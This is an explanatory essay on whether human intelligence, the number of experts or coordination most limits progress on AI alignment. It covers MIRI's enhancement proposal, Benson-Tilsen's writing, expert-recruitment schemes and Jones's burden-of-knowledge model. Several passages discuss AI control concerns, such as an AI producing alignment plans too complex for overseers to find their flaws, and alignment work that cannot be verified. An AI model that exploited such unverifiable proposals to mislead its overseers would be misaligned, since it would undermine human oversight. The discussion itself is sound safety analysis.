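# Is human intelligence, the number of experts or coordination the main bottleneck on hard scientific and AI safety problems?

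## What the question means and how to tell a bottleneck

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or humanity intend. People have worked on it since the early 2000s but disagree about why it remains unsolved. They disagree most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because people could not supervise such a system the way they supervise weaker ones.

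The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, takes one of the most pessimistic views in the field. In a footnote to its strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment with its current abilities, but should make itself smarter first and then return to the problem. Others at MIRI have different levels of hope. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call making humans smarter the most promising of several paths and say they want people to explore the others too.

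In the comments on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), one reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment and that many of them started from similar assumptions, so the reader thought their failure proved little. Wei Dai, who had argued for enhancement in 2011, thought MIRI was overconfident because he doubted that anyone could be so certain, this far ahead, of how hard the problem is.

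Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, had already complained that too few people work on alignment. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and concluded that slow progress so far is almost no evidence that alignment is intractable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the AI safety field at roughly 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the earlier counts, and suggested that the true figure might be 50 to 100% higher.

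Others blame organisation. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the main obstacle to the plan of having AI systems do alignment research is structural barriers and weak institutional capacity.

There are three competing answers. One is that the hardest problems are beyond today's best minds, so people must become smarter before they can solve them. Another is that enough able people already exist, but far more of them should be working on these problems. The third is that talent matters less than how institutions divide the work, judge the results and set the pace.

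### The terms

Human intelligence amplification, or enhancement for short, is technology that makes people substantially better at solving problems. Its advocates discuss routes such as embryo selection and gene editing. Expert pooling means having many existing experts work on one problem, in a team or as a field. Coordination covers how people divide work, share results, allocate attention and money, and agree on rules and how fast to proceed.

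IQ is a score on a set of tests, typically of reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. Test makers scale it so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2% of people score above 130, which is two SDs above the mean. A score shows where a person stands relative to other people. The scale has no natural zero, so it is meaningless to say that someone with an IQ of 150 is one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

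Research also draws on things that IQ tests do not measure. The commenter who counted alignment's original thinkers recalled that Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, even after Einstein had published, because neither would give up the older notions of space and time. Neither man lacked intelligence, so this looks like a failure of judgement. Knowledge matters too, since a brilliant newcomer cannot extend results she has not learned, and so does persistence, since some problems take years of dead ends. "Ability" therefore includes more than IQ, and "peak ability" means the ability of the most capable individuals working on a problem, as distinct from the average ability or the number of people.

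Verifiability is how easily people who could not have found a solution can recognise that it is correct. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take a computer weeks, but anyone with a calculator program can check the answer by multiplying. Alignment research seems much harder to verify. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that it includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so a whole programme of work could look compelling while containing errors that nobody has noticed. In a remark that circulated in the discussion of MIRI's update, Yudkowsky doubted that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would suffice without human enhancement, and added that present institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work.

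Writers differ in how broadly they define "alignment", and the definition affects the answer. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer restricts it to interventions that direct an AI to act in ways favourable to people, which leaves out campaigns against building the AI. Aschenbrenner's definition is narrower still, that the system should reliably do what its operator tells it. A commenter replied to him that alignment with humanity in general is impossible in principle, because people, companies and nations want incompatible things. If the goal is alignment with humanity in general, cleverer researchers would not be enough, because part of the difficulty is a conflict of interests.

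### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the research input that would add most to progress if increased, for a given cost and within the time available. People often use the word more loosely to mean any input that would help if there were more of it, but that includes nearly all of them.

Development economists have a method for finding what limits a country's growth, which Santos and Hani build on in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. It defines the "most binding constraint" as the distortion whose removal is estimated to raise growth the most, so an economist can identify it only by comparing it with the other candidates. Ghana, for example, expanded its schools greatly after 1970 and by 2005 was not far behind the level France had reached in 1995, but its income per head stagnated. Thailand made the least progress in schooling of the countries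 that Santos and Hani compare, yet its income boomed. More schooling was presumably good for Ghanaians, but evidently either a lack of it was not what held the economy back or the schools were not producing skills.

Santos and Hani also distinguish a shortage of skills from a misallocation of skills, in which the skills exist but the firms that need them cannot get them. The same distinction applies to the dispute over alignment. Soares recommends enhancement, but in a passage that a commenter quoted under MIRI's update, he denied that alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He was less hopeful because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, which, taken alone, is a complaint about allocation.

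Mercer-Blackman writes in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom yields priorities when development banks use it, because almost every issue turns out to be a major constraint in some context. Whether this is a fault of the method or a fact about economies depends on how the inputs combine, as a toy model can show.

Suppose that research output depends on the quality of the researchers (Q), their number (N) and their coordination (C), each measured in suitable units. In the first model,

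output = min(Q, N, C).

If Q is 8, N is 3 and C is 5, output is 3. Doubling the quality of everyone changes nothing. Raising N to 5 lifts output to 5, and from there only a rise in both N and C will help. In such a world there is one right answer to the question of what limits progress, at least for a while, and money spent on anything else is wasted. In the second model,

output = Q^0.5 × N^0.3 × C^0.2.

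Here a 10% rise in quality adds about 4.9% to output, a 10% rise in numbers about 2.9%, and a 10% rise in coordination about 1.9%. The exponents are invented, so the larger one for quality is not evidence that quality matters most. Every input now raises output, so the choice between them depends on cost and time. If 10% more quality costs three times as much as 10% more coordination, the money that buys 10% more coordination buys only about 3.3% more quality. That much quality adds about 1.7% to output, compared with 1.9% from coordination, so coordination is the better purchase despite its smaller exponent. An input that arrives after the deadline adds nothing, whatever its price. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the first step in their plan is to shut down frontier AI development.

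People who talk about "the" bottleneck often assume the first model without saying so. Economists treat both models as members of one family, indexed by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0 the formula becomes the minimum, at 1 it becomes the multiplied form (the Cobb-Douglas function), and above 1 the inputs replace each other easily. In principle, researchers can estimate the elasticity from data to test whether the first model is right.

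Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do so for two other inputs, research computing power and staff, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how far the labs shifted from staff to computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes. When they counted experiments near the scale of the largest current models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the minimum. So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. Both estimates are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate, in particular, badly wrong. They also treat all staff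 as alike.

Other models do not settle the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 for labour and computing, which falls between the values in the two toy models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adopts the multiplied form and gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour makes up around 70% of spending on research and development. But that exponent covers all kinds of thinking together, and nobody can use prices to divide it between quality, numbers and coordination, because coordination has no market wage.

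### The best of many draws

Quality and number are also less independent than two separate letters suggest. Add people to a field and the ablest person in it will probably be abler than before. How much abler? Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution and that a field recruits n people at random. The expected ability of the best, in SDs above the mean, is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, sets out:

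E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

The integral runs over all values of x. Here φ(x) is the density of the normal curve at x, Φ(x) is the share of people who fall below x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that all n−1 other recruits fall below x. The integral has no simple closed form. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.54 SD for the best of ten. For larger groups, *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) gives a good approximation: the point below which a share 0.5264^(1/n) of the population lies. The essayist Gwern checked it against simulations and found that it runs about 0.3 IQ points (0.02 SD) low on average. The following figures include that correction.

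| People drawn at random | Expected best, in SD above the mean | The same as an IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 158 |

Each tenfold increase in group size raises the group's expected peak ability by less than the one before. Raising the whole distribution by one SD raises expected peak ability by one SD, whatever the group's size. A field of 1,000 would have to grow to around 50,000 to get the same gain through recruitment. This comparison considers only peak ability and assumes that someone can deliver an enhancement of that size.

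The arithmetic can overstate the gains from enhancement, because it starts from a field of average people, which no one proposes to do, and a technology that adds one SD to an average person may add less to someone already at the top. It also assumes that recruits are drawn at random, but no field recruits that way. If alignment has already attracted the ablest people who could do it, another thousand recruits will barely raise the ability of its best person. A few well-chosen recruits could raise it more than the table suggests if most of the ablest people are elsewhere in machine learning, as Aschenbrenner believed. The best person's answer also helps the group only if the others can recognise it, which again depends on how easily the answer can be verified.

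### Problems differ

Some problems depend almost entirely on the ability of the best person working on them. Special relativity needed one person to drop one assumption, and a hundred competent physicists who kept that assumption could not have compensated by working harder. Other problems divide into parts that ordinary specialists can complete separately, so progress depends on how many specialists there are and how well they coordinate to fit the parts together. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* illustrated the two extremes with the law of gravitation, which took one person, Newton, and the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, though the commenter acknowledged that these numbers came from ChatGPT. Most real projects involve both kinds of work. For example, a single insight may open up a problem that then takes thousands of people to finish.

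Problems also differ in whether they allow repeated trials. A chemist whose reaction fails can change the temperature and run it again, and over many attempts, patience and more people can make up for much of a lack of insight. Mars landings leave less room for trial and error. Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have been lost to something they had not perfectly anticipated. Space agencies can still build another probe after a failure. When a problem allows only one real attempt, people have to know that the solution is right before they use it, which makes good judgement and the ability to verify solutions especially important.

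Much of the disagreement over alignment is about where it falls on this second scale. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity will not survive a serious mistake with superintelligence, so researchers can't rely on the usual process of trial and error. Aschenbrenner regards alignment as a machine-learning problem on which researchers can run more and more informative experiments as models improve, and he wanted an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines. They could both be partly right, because researchers can repeat experiments on weaker systems but may get only one chance at the first use of a superintelligent one. We would then need to find out how much researchers can learn about that first use from the experiments.

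## The case for raising human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody alive could know in advance that a solution to alignment was right, but that somewhat abler people might. They make the case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't number their steps, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Alignment is solvable, but it is too hard for the best researchers alive, at least in the time they have.
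2. Those researchers cannot reliably tell a correct solution from an incorrect one.
3. The first serious failure with a superintelligence may kill everyone, so nobody would learn from it.
4. People one or two steps abler than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might solve it, and would know when they had.
5. Such people would still want roughly what other people want.

So making people smarter is a better bet than leaving alignment to today's researchers or handing it to AI systems.

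Yudkowsky said in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nothing about alignment is impossible in principle. He thought that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, people today could carry out a solution, but they lack the ideas and a way of recognising them. A hundred textbooks of which only one was right would therefore help much less.

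A problem can be too hard for everyone alive and still be solved later by people who are no smarter. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years. Nobody supposes that Andrew Wiles, who proved it in the 1990s, had to be cleverer than Euler, since he had two more centuries of mathematics to work with. So to show that some problems require smarter people, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claims about recognition and failure.

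Their evidence on whether people can recognise good plans comes from the AI field. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of the supplement, describes a favourable case in which everyone is human, nobody is trying to fool anyone and people have years to think. Even then, they write, the field has not shown that it can tell good plans from bad ones, and they point to plans they consider hopeless, such as Elon Musk's idea of an AI that seeks truth above all. This argument is partly circular, since someone who likes Musk's plan will conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares are the ones who can't tell. But it does at least show that, whichever side is right, many capable people are wrong about alignment and the field has no agreed way to find out who they are.

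They give the same difficulty as their reason for not handing the problem to AI. An AI able to solve it would have to be capable enough to be dangerous, and people would still have to judge its proposals. If developers keep asking for new plans until they can find no flaw, they may end up with a plan too complicated for them to find its flaws.

### Alchemists and Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the recognition problem with alchemy. Someone who has had a great alchemical revelation is in a very different state of knowledge from someone who knows enough nuclear physics to turn lead into gold. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that the physicist would knock out neutrons, but it would have to be protons, because a gold nucleus has three fewer of them than a lead nucleus.) The alchemists did not notice which state they were in, and at humanity's actual level of skill, people reliably mistook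 false knowledge for real knowledge.

The history of alchemy shows that serious people can be wrong for centuries without realising it, and that even great ability is no protection, since Newton spent years on alchemy. But Newton's example is awkward for the rest of the argument, because it is unclear why someone a step or two abler would be immune to the same mistake. The chemists who eventually gave alchemy up were not, as far as anyone knows, cleverer than Newton. They had better balances, purer substances and a growing stock of published results, and today an ordinary chemistry student knows that no furnace will turn lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that chemists built up this knowledge through thousands of failures that they survived, whereas they think people would not survive such failures with a superintelligence.

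Yudkowsky and Soares give Einstein as an example of someone who needed very little correction from experiment. He worked out general relativity, the theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, from the evidence he had, long before anyone put clocks in satellites and found that they ran at a different rate from clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that people can work this way, though few do, and that more capable people might do it reliably.

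Even Einstein did not reliably arrive at correct theories. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version of general relativity with the wrong equations, and Einstein defended it for about two years before giving it up. He also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. He seems to have had little sense of which of his ideas would hold up. Physicists could tell that general relativity held up because it gave the right figure for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit and correctly predicted how far the sun would bend starlight. Einstein's example is also subject to a selection effect, because people who thought just as hard about false ideas are less famous.

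Neither example is evidence that the ability to know when one is right rises steeply just above the human range. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people a little smarter than Einstein would notice and correct for their own rationalising and confirmation bias, but this is an intuition extrapolated from a few famous people.

They also describe the result in two different ways. In one, the enhanced researchers succeed whenever they expect to. In the other, they still make plenty of mistakes but are not systematically overconfident. The second, weaker result may not be enough. Suppose a design for a superintelligence rests on 20 independent judgements, and the researchers are 99% sure of each. If they are perfectly calibrated, each judgement has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Good calibration would at least let the researchers see this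 risk and decide not to go ahead, which might save everyone's life but would not solve alignment.

### How many people, and how able

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and now works on enhancement. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he proposes using technology, most likely genetic, to create many people who are 7 SDs above the mean in cognitive ability. That would be 205 on the IQ scale, though no test can measure it. About one person in a billion is 6 SDs above the mean, and about one in a trillion is 7. He does not aim higher because he thinks that would add unnecessary risk. His concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what human minds can do. He thinks that getting through its creation safely will probably require solving philosophical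 problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available.

Seven SDs above the mean may not be far beyond anyone who has ever lived. By the approximation behind the earlier table of random draws, the ablest of the eight billion people now alive should be about 6.4 SDs above the mean, if the normal curve holds that far out. Benson-Tilsen's goal would then exceed that person's level by only about 0.6 SD. The bigger change would be in numbers, because there would be many such people instead of perhaps one, who may work on something else. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise want many enhanced researchers. The case for enhancement is therefore partly a case for more people, but at a level of ability where recruitment cannot find them.

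A co-author of an essay on using gene editing to have more intelligent children guessed, in a discussion of the essay, that peak intelligence matters much more for alignment than the number of geniuses. The co-author argued that someone eventually has to understand how to steer a superintelligence, and that extra people add little when a problem is very hard and nobody knows how to verify solutions.

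Suppose a thousand people each propose an answer and one of them is right. If anyone can check an answer, the group does as well as its best member, and each extra person improves the odds. But if nobody can, the group has no way to tell the right answer from the 999 wrong ones. Someone who could both find the answer and know it was right would avoid this problem herself. She would still have to persuade the governments and companies that build AI, which would be choosing between her and rivals who sound just as sure. Unless she can put her reasoning in a form that less able people can check, those governments and companies won't be able to tell that she is right.

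### Decades of work, after a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares advocate enhancement, but they say that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot run alongside AI development. Even if medical technology produced people well past Einstein's level, they write, those people probably could not align a superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. They also say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work at all, but are more confident that it deserves more investment than it gets. Benson-Tilsen goes further and says he is convinced that enhancement is the only way forward for humanity.

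In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), Riccardo Zucco objected that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen largely accepted the point, though he thought 15 to 20 years more likely, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20. A co-author of the gene-editing essay (not the one who made the claim about peak ability) estimated a more than 90% chance that, on the current trajectory, AGI will arrive before such children grow up.

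Benson-Tilsen replied that nobody should be more than 80% sure of AGI within 15 years, and that even with fairly short timelines, having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 might cut existential risk by roughly one percentage point. He did not derive that figure there, but an example with invented inputs shows how it could arise. If there is a 10% chance that AGI first arrives between year 40 and year 50, and enhanced people would cut the chance of catastrophe in that case by 10 percentage points, the gain is 0.1 × 0.1, or one percentage point. The second input assumes that enhancement works.

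Benson-Tilsen, too, wants AI development to stop or slow first, so enhancement can be the bottleneck only once a halt or slowdown has provided more time. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the supplement's appeal to biotechnologists, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that smarter people could also design better treaties and social norms. That might help keep a halt in place, but these people would be born too late to negotiate the start of one.

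Benson-Tilsen has become so pessimistic about alignment that he is unsure what the main benefit of raising human intelligence would be. Some of the enhanced children might solve alignment, or they might find another way to make the world safe.

### Narrow targets and the reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues more generally that human intelligence amplification (HIA) should help good projects more than bad ones. One reason is that good outcomes are narrow targets, so people need more understanding to reach them than to cause large harms. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how, and what to do afterwards. It is also much easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get usable power from it. The other reason is that people who only want a powerful AI can fail and try again many times, while people who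 need a safe one may not be able to.

This argument has merit, but its last step depends on how large the increase in intelligence is. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, building a dangerous AI takes an ability of 5, building a safe one takes 9, and people are now at 4. Raising them to 6 makes only the dangerous AI possible, while raising them to 10 makes both possible. The narrowness of the good target is therefore a reason to worry about a modest increase, even if a large one would be welcome.

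Benson-Tilsen also uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose status quo bias. Under this test, anyone who objects to both raising and lowering a trait must explain why its present level is best. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that it is implausible that the present level is exactly the safest, so raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this is not a proof.

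Someone who fears AI can reject the opening claim, because a less intelligent humanity might have built AI much later or never. Risk could rise with intelligence up to the point where people can build a superintelligence, and fall only once they can align one. If we are still in the range where risk rises, a little more intelligence makes things worse. So the test puts the burden of explanation on those who defend the present level of intelligence, but it doesn't work against someone who thinks people are already too intelligent where AI is concerned.

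Benson-Tilsen gives another answer in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where he argues against his own position. Laws, professional norms and habits of public debate have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in intelligence could disrupt whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology. This is a reason to think the present level of intelligence is better than a slightly higher or lower one, even if nobody chose it.

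### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

That second essay lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of why enhancement might increase the risk from AGI. He does not believe all of them, but some give him real pause. He assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

He suggests that very able people tend to like technical puzzles, and AI research offers plenty of them along with money and status. Extra ability helps most with research held back by a lack of difficult ideas. That includes exploratory AI research, which people can do on ordinary computers and governments would struggle to detect. Persuading the public and passing laws would speed up less, because they depend more on legwork and on giving people time to take in the danger.

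Alignment may also benefit less than AI development from the extra ability. AI developers can run experiments, combine ideas and split the work among many people. Benson-Tilsen thinks progress in alignment often means discovering another constraint that a solution must satisfy, and each researcher has to learn the known constraints before they can search in the right place. Alignment would therefore gain mostly from extremely able people, while AI development would also gain from a large number of somewhat abler ones. That supports the claim that peak ability matters more than numbers in alignment, but it also makes enhancing everyone's intelligence look more dangerous.

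Raising human intelligence would not be enough even if it sped up alignment research as much as AGI research. If AGI is 20 years away and an alignment solution is 40 years away, doubling the speed of both would cut those times to 10 and 20 years, and AGI would still arrive first.

Benson-Tilsen's strongest reply is that the leaders of AI research don't want to die either, and that smarter people would see the danger more easily. He compares them to someone who understands exponential growth well enough to be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as the danger becomes more concrete to them. He also hopes that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AGI. Zucco doubts that society would give up AGI, and Benson-Tilsen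 says he is quite uncertain too.

A commenter on the second essay offered some evidence against the hope that more intelligent people will see the danger. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet said almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter objected that this figure applies norms from rich countries to the whole world. With a global mean of 90, it falls to about a million, which hardly changes the point. Many of those people may simply think the risk is small, or have other work to do. But Benson-Tilsen believes that the danger is extreme and that intelligence helps people see it, and anyone who holds both views has to explain why so few of the most intelligent people have acted.

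He also replies that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that may take more brainpower to solve. He could say the same about any objection. The reply gives a reason to think that intelligence would eventually be useful, but not that the benefit would come before the harm. He also doubts that some critics are sincere, because people who really thought that society turns cleverness to bad ends should be working full time on why. But the critics' sincerity has no bearing on whether they are right.

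### Values and judgement

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have essentially the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, so their motives should differ from other people's far less than an AI's would. This argument is reasonable as a comparison with AI, but it does not show that any particular genius is trustworthy, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people might reasonably fear a power grab. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

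This plan differs from Benson-Tilsen's. A selected team would avoid much of the worry that enhancement for everyone will speed up AI development, but it concentrates power in a few people whom others may be unable to supervise. Open access spreads the power but again raises the worry about faster AI development. Benson-Tilsen himself lists the possibility that society would be worse at regulating extremely able people, because others would find it harder to understand what they were doing or to notice when they were lying. In the debate under *New cause area*, a commenter called titotal reminded him that the people who develop a technology have little say in how others use it.

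Good motives are also not enough without judgement. Benson-Tilsen asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Technology can most easily raise what people can measure, which in practice means IQ. Alignment, he says, also takes patience, humility about one's own ideas and a habit of looking for ways a design could fail. He thinks these are less closely related to IQ than technical skill is. If judgement were the scarcest input in the first toy model, raising IQ would add nothing.

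He calls the objection only partially valid and answers that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks too, and that even good values depend on understanding. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much judgement improves when IQ rises, and the case for enhancement depends heavily on that.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples suggests that it may not improve automatically. The person who wrote the American guidelines that called for short passwords full of symbols apologised in 2017, when the guidelines were retracted, yet banks still demanded such passwords in 2025. The correct answer was public and easy to understand, and the banks could afford experts. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the banks' chief executives did not know whom to believe, or that good passwords mattered too little to profits.

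## The case for assembling many experts

Benson-Tilsen estimates that an enhanced child would need 15 to 20 years to become a researcher, yet hardly any of today's very able adults work on alignment. Some people who want to recruit them would pay a handful of the world's most brilliant people to switch fields, while others would fund large numbers of young researchers.

### A few of the best, or a great many

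Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed a prestigious fellowship that would pay someone like the mathematician Terence Tao about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. All winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, might qualify, as might champion programmers and anyone else leading alignment researchers would want on a "dream team". Fellows would be paid for their time, whatever they produced. The organisers could start with a two-week retreat, with one week for reading and one for talking to people in the field, and then offer the fellowship to attendees who became interested.

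Colbourn thinks a lone genius is more likely to solve alignment than to solve climate change. A new source of energy would still need many people to roll it out, whereas the makers of the first AGI might only need to accept one proof and build it into one system. This assumes a solution would look like a proof, which is also the form other people can check most easily.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested something similar for a later date. He said on the company's podcast that when AI gets close to a dangerous "gray zone", it might be best to stop pushing performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, perhaps proving things about them mathematically. He said all the world's greatest minds should then work on the problem, like the Avengers assembling, and that he had already talked to Tao about it. Colbourn worries that nobody will get a clear signal that the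 gray zone has begun, so he would assemble the experts now. Hassabis's version also needs a pause, which rival companies would have to agree on.

In an online discussion about hiring Tao, one commenter had given up on recruiting geniuses and proposed funding a large number of doctoral students instead. The plan would promise 80% of them a research post for three to five years afterwards and give 80% of those a permanent job. In total, 64% of the students would get permanent jobs, far better odds than most academic fields offer. The commenter argued that mathematicians who like interesting problems care less about money than about having a secure post before they are 35, and cited France, which remains strong in mathematics although it pays researchers badly. The commenter also thought it was wrong to assume that only geniuses are useful in a young field.

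Colbourn accepts that peak ability matters most but complains that the field has not recruited the most able people alive. Recruiting in bulk does little to raise peak ability. By the earlier approximation, doubling a field of 600 randomly chosen people would raise the expected ability of its best member by only about 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points. So bulk recruitment makes sense only if alignment has plenty of useful work for people who are merely good at research.

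The two proposals also compete for money. One of Colbourn's readers, who had a master's degree from Oxford, offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000, arguing that people like him would actually turn up and could get through the tedious experiments. Tao's $5 million would pay for 20 people at that rate. Colbourn reasonably asked for evidence that the reader was worth the money, but a funder who recruits in bulk has to make that judgment about hundreds of people.

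### The burden of knowledge

A more general reason for putting many people on a problem comes from economics. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing very little and learn at a limited rate. As a field accumulates knowledge, each newcomer has more to learn before she can add to it. She can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or she can master a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest.

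His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and may have been the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for the same pattern in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technical categories. He found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes to a public website of birth dates, though he warns that they are not a random sample. Among those who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

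Teams might have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper travel and communication, but those less easily explain the differences Jones found between fields. For each patent, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the ones those cited, and so on, as a rough measure of how much knowledge it built on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and lone inventors in those areas switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, though bigger budgets in drug research could account for part of that gap.

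Surprisingly, age at first patent hardly differed between fields, and was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose both their field and how much to study. If one field demanded much more training for the same income, people would avoid it until the lack of competition made it worth entering. In the model, everyone therefore gets about the same amount of education, and people in deeper fields cover a smaller share of what there is to know.

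In the model, the knowledge an invention requires lies around a circle. If the circle holds D units of knowledge and each person learns K of them, the team needs D/K people, rounded up. With D = 10 and K = 4, the team needs three people. If D doubles to 20 and people study harder, raising K to 5, it needs four, even though each member knows more.

Teams do not fully make up for the loss, because Jones assumes that people with narrower knowledge also have fewer good ideas. The long-run growth rate of productivity in his model is

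g = (1 − σ)n / (1 − χ + βs).

Here n is the growth rate of the population, and therefore of the number of researchers, and σ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. χ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if the easy ideas are running out. β measures how much a person's output depends on the breadth of their knowledge. s, which combines two of Jones's parameters, is the percentage by which expertise narrows when productivity rises by 1%. If n is 1%, σ and χ are both 0.2 and β is 0.5, productivity grows by 1% a year when expertise does not narrow (s = 0), but by only about 0.67% when s is 0.8.

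If the number of researchers stops growing, n is zero and so is long-run growth. A single burst of recruitment would therefore speed up research only for a while. That limit matters a lot for an economy that needs to grow indefinitely, but much less for a project that needs one solution before a deadline.

Jones gives no reason to prefer pooling experts to enhancing individuals. With D = 20, doubling what each person can learn, from K = 5 to K = 10, cuts the team from four people to two. Pooling has the advantage mainly because specialists are available now. Whether larger teams make more breakthroughs is a separate question.

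It is also unclear how heavy the burden of knowledge is in alignment. Colbourn says the field is so young that a week of core readings might be enough for a newcomer with fresh ideas. If he is right, the field has little knowledge to divide up, and Jones's argument barely applies.

But alignment may also depend on older and deeper fields. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper on the website of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to supervising finished systems. They want cognitive and social scientists to study where that judgement fails, for example because people are biased, run out of attention or cannot check work outside their expertise. Few people could master both that research and machine learning, so alignment needs many sorts of expert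 if it is mostly work of this kind. A large team of specialists may not help much if the main obstacle is one missing idea.

### Can anyone judge what the experts produce?

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to doubt that hiring experts would work. He was arguing against handing alignment to AI systems, but he based his argument on what happens when people hire human experts, so it applies just as well to a foundation that hires Tao.

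Wentworth begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why he can't draw them, without success. Wentworth expects something similar whenever people hire experts to do thinking they could not do themselves. They may misunderstand what the expert tells them. They may hire a confident fool, because it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. Worst of all, they may not notice that anything has gone wrong, in which case they cannot learn by trial and error. He therefore thinks the client's own ignorance is the main bottleneck.

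In the comments, Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves far too much. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself, and the chief executive of Boeing could not design an airliner, yet Apple and Boeing both make products that work. They can do this because checking work is often easier than doing it.

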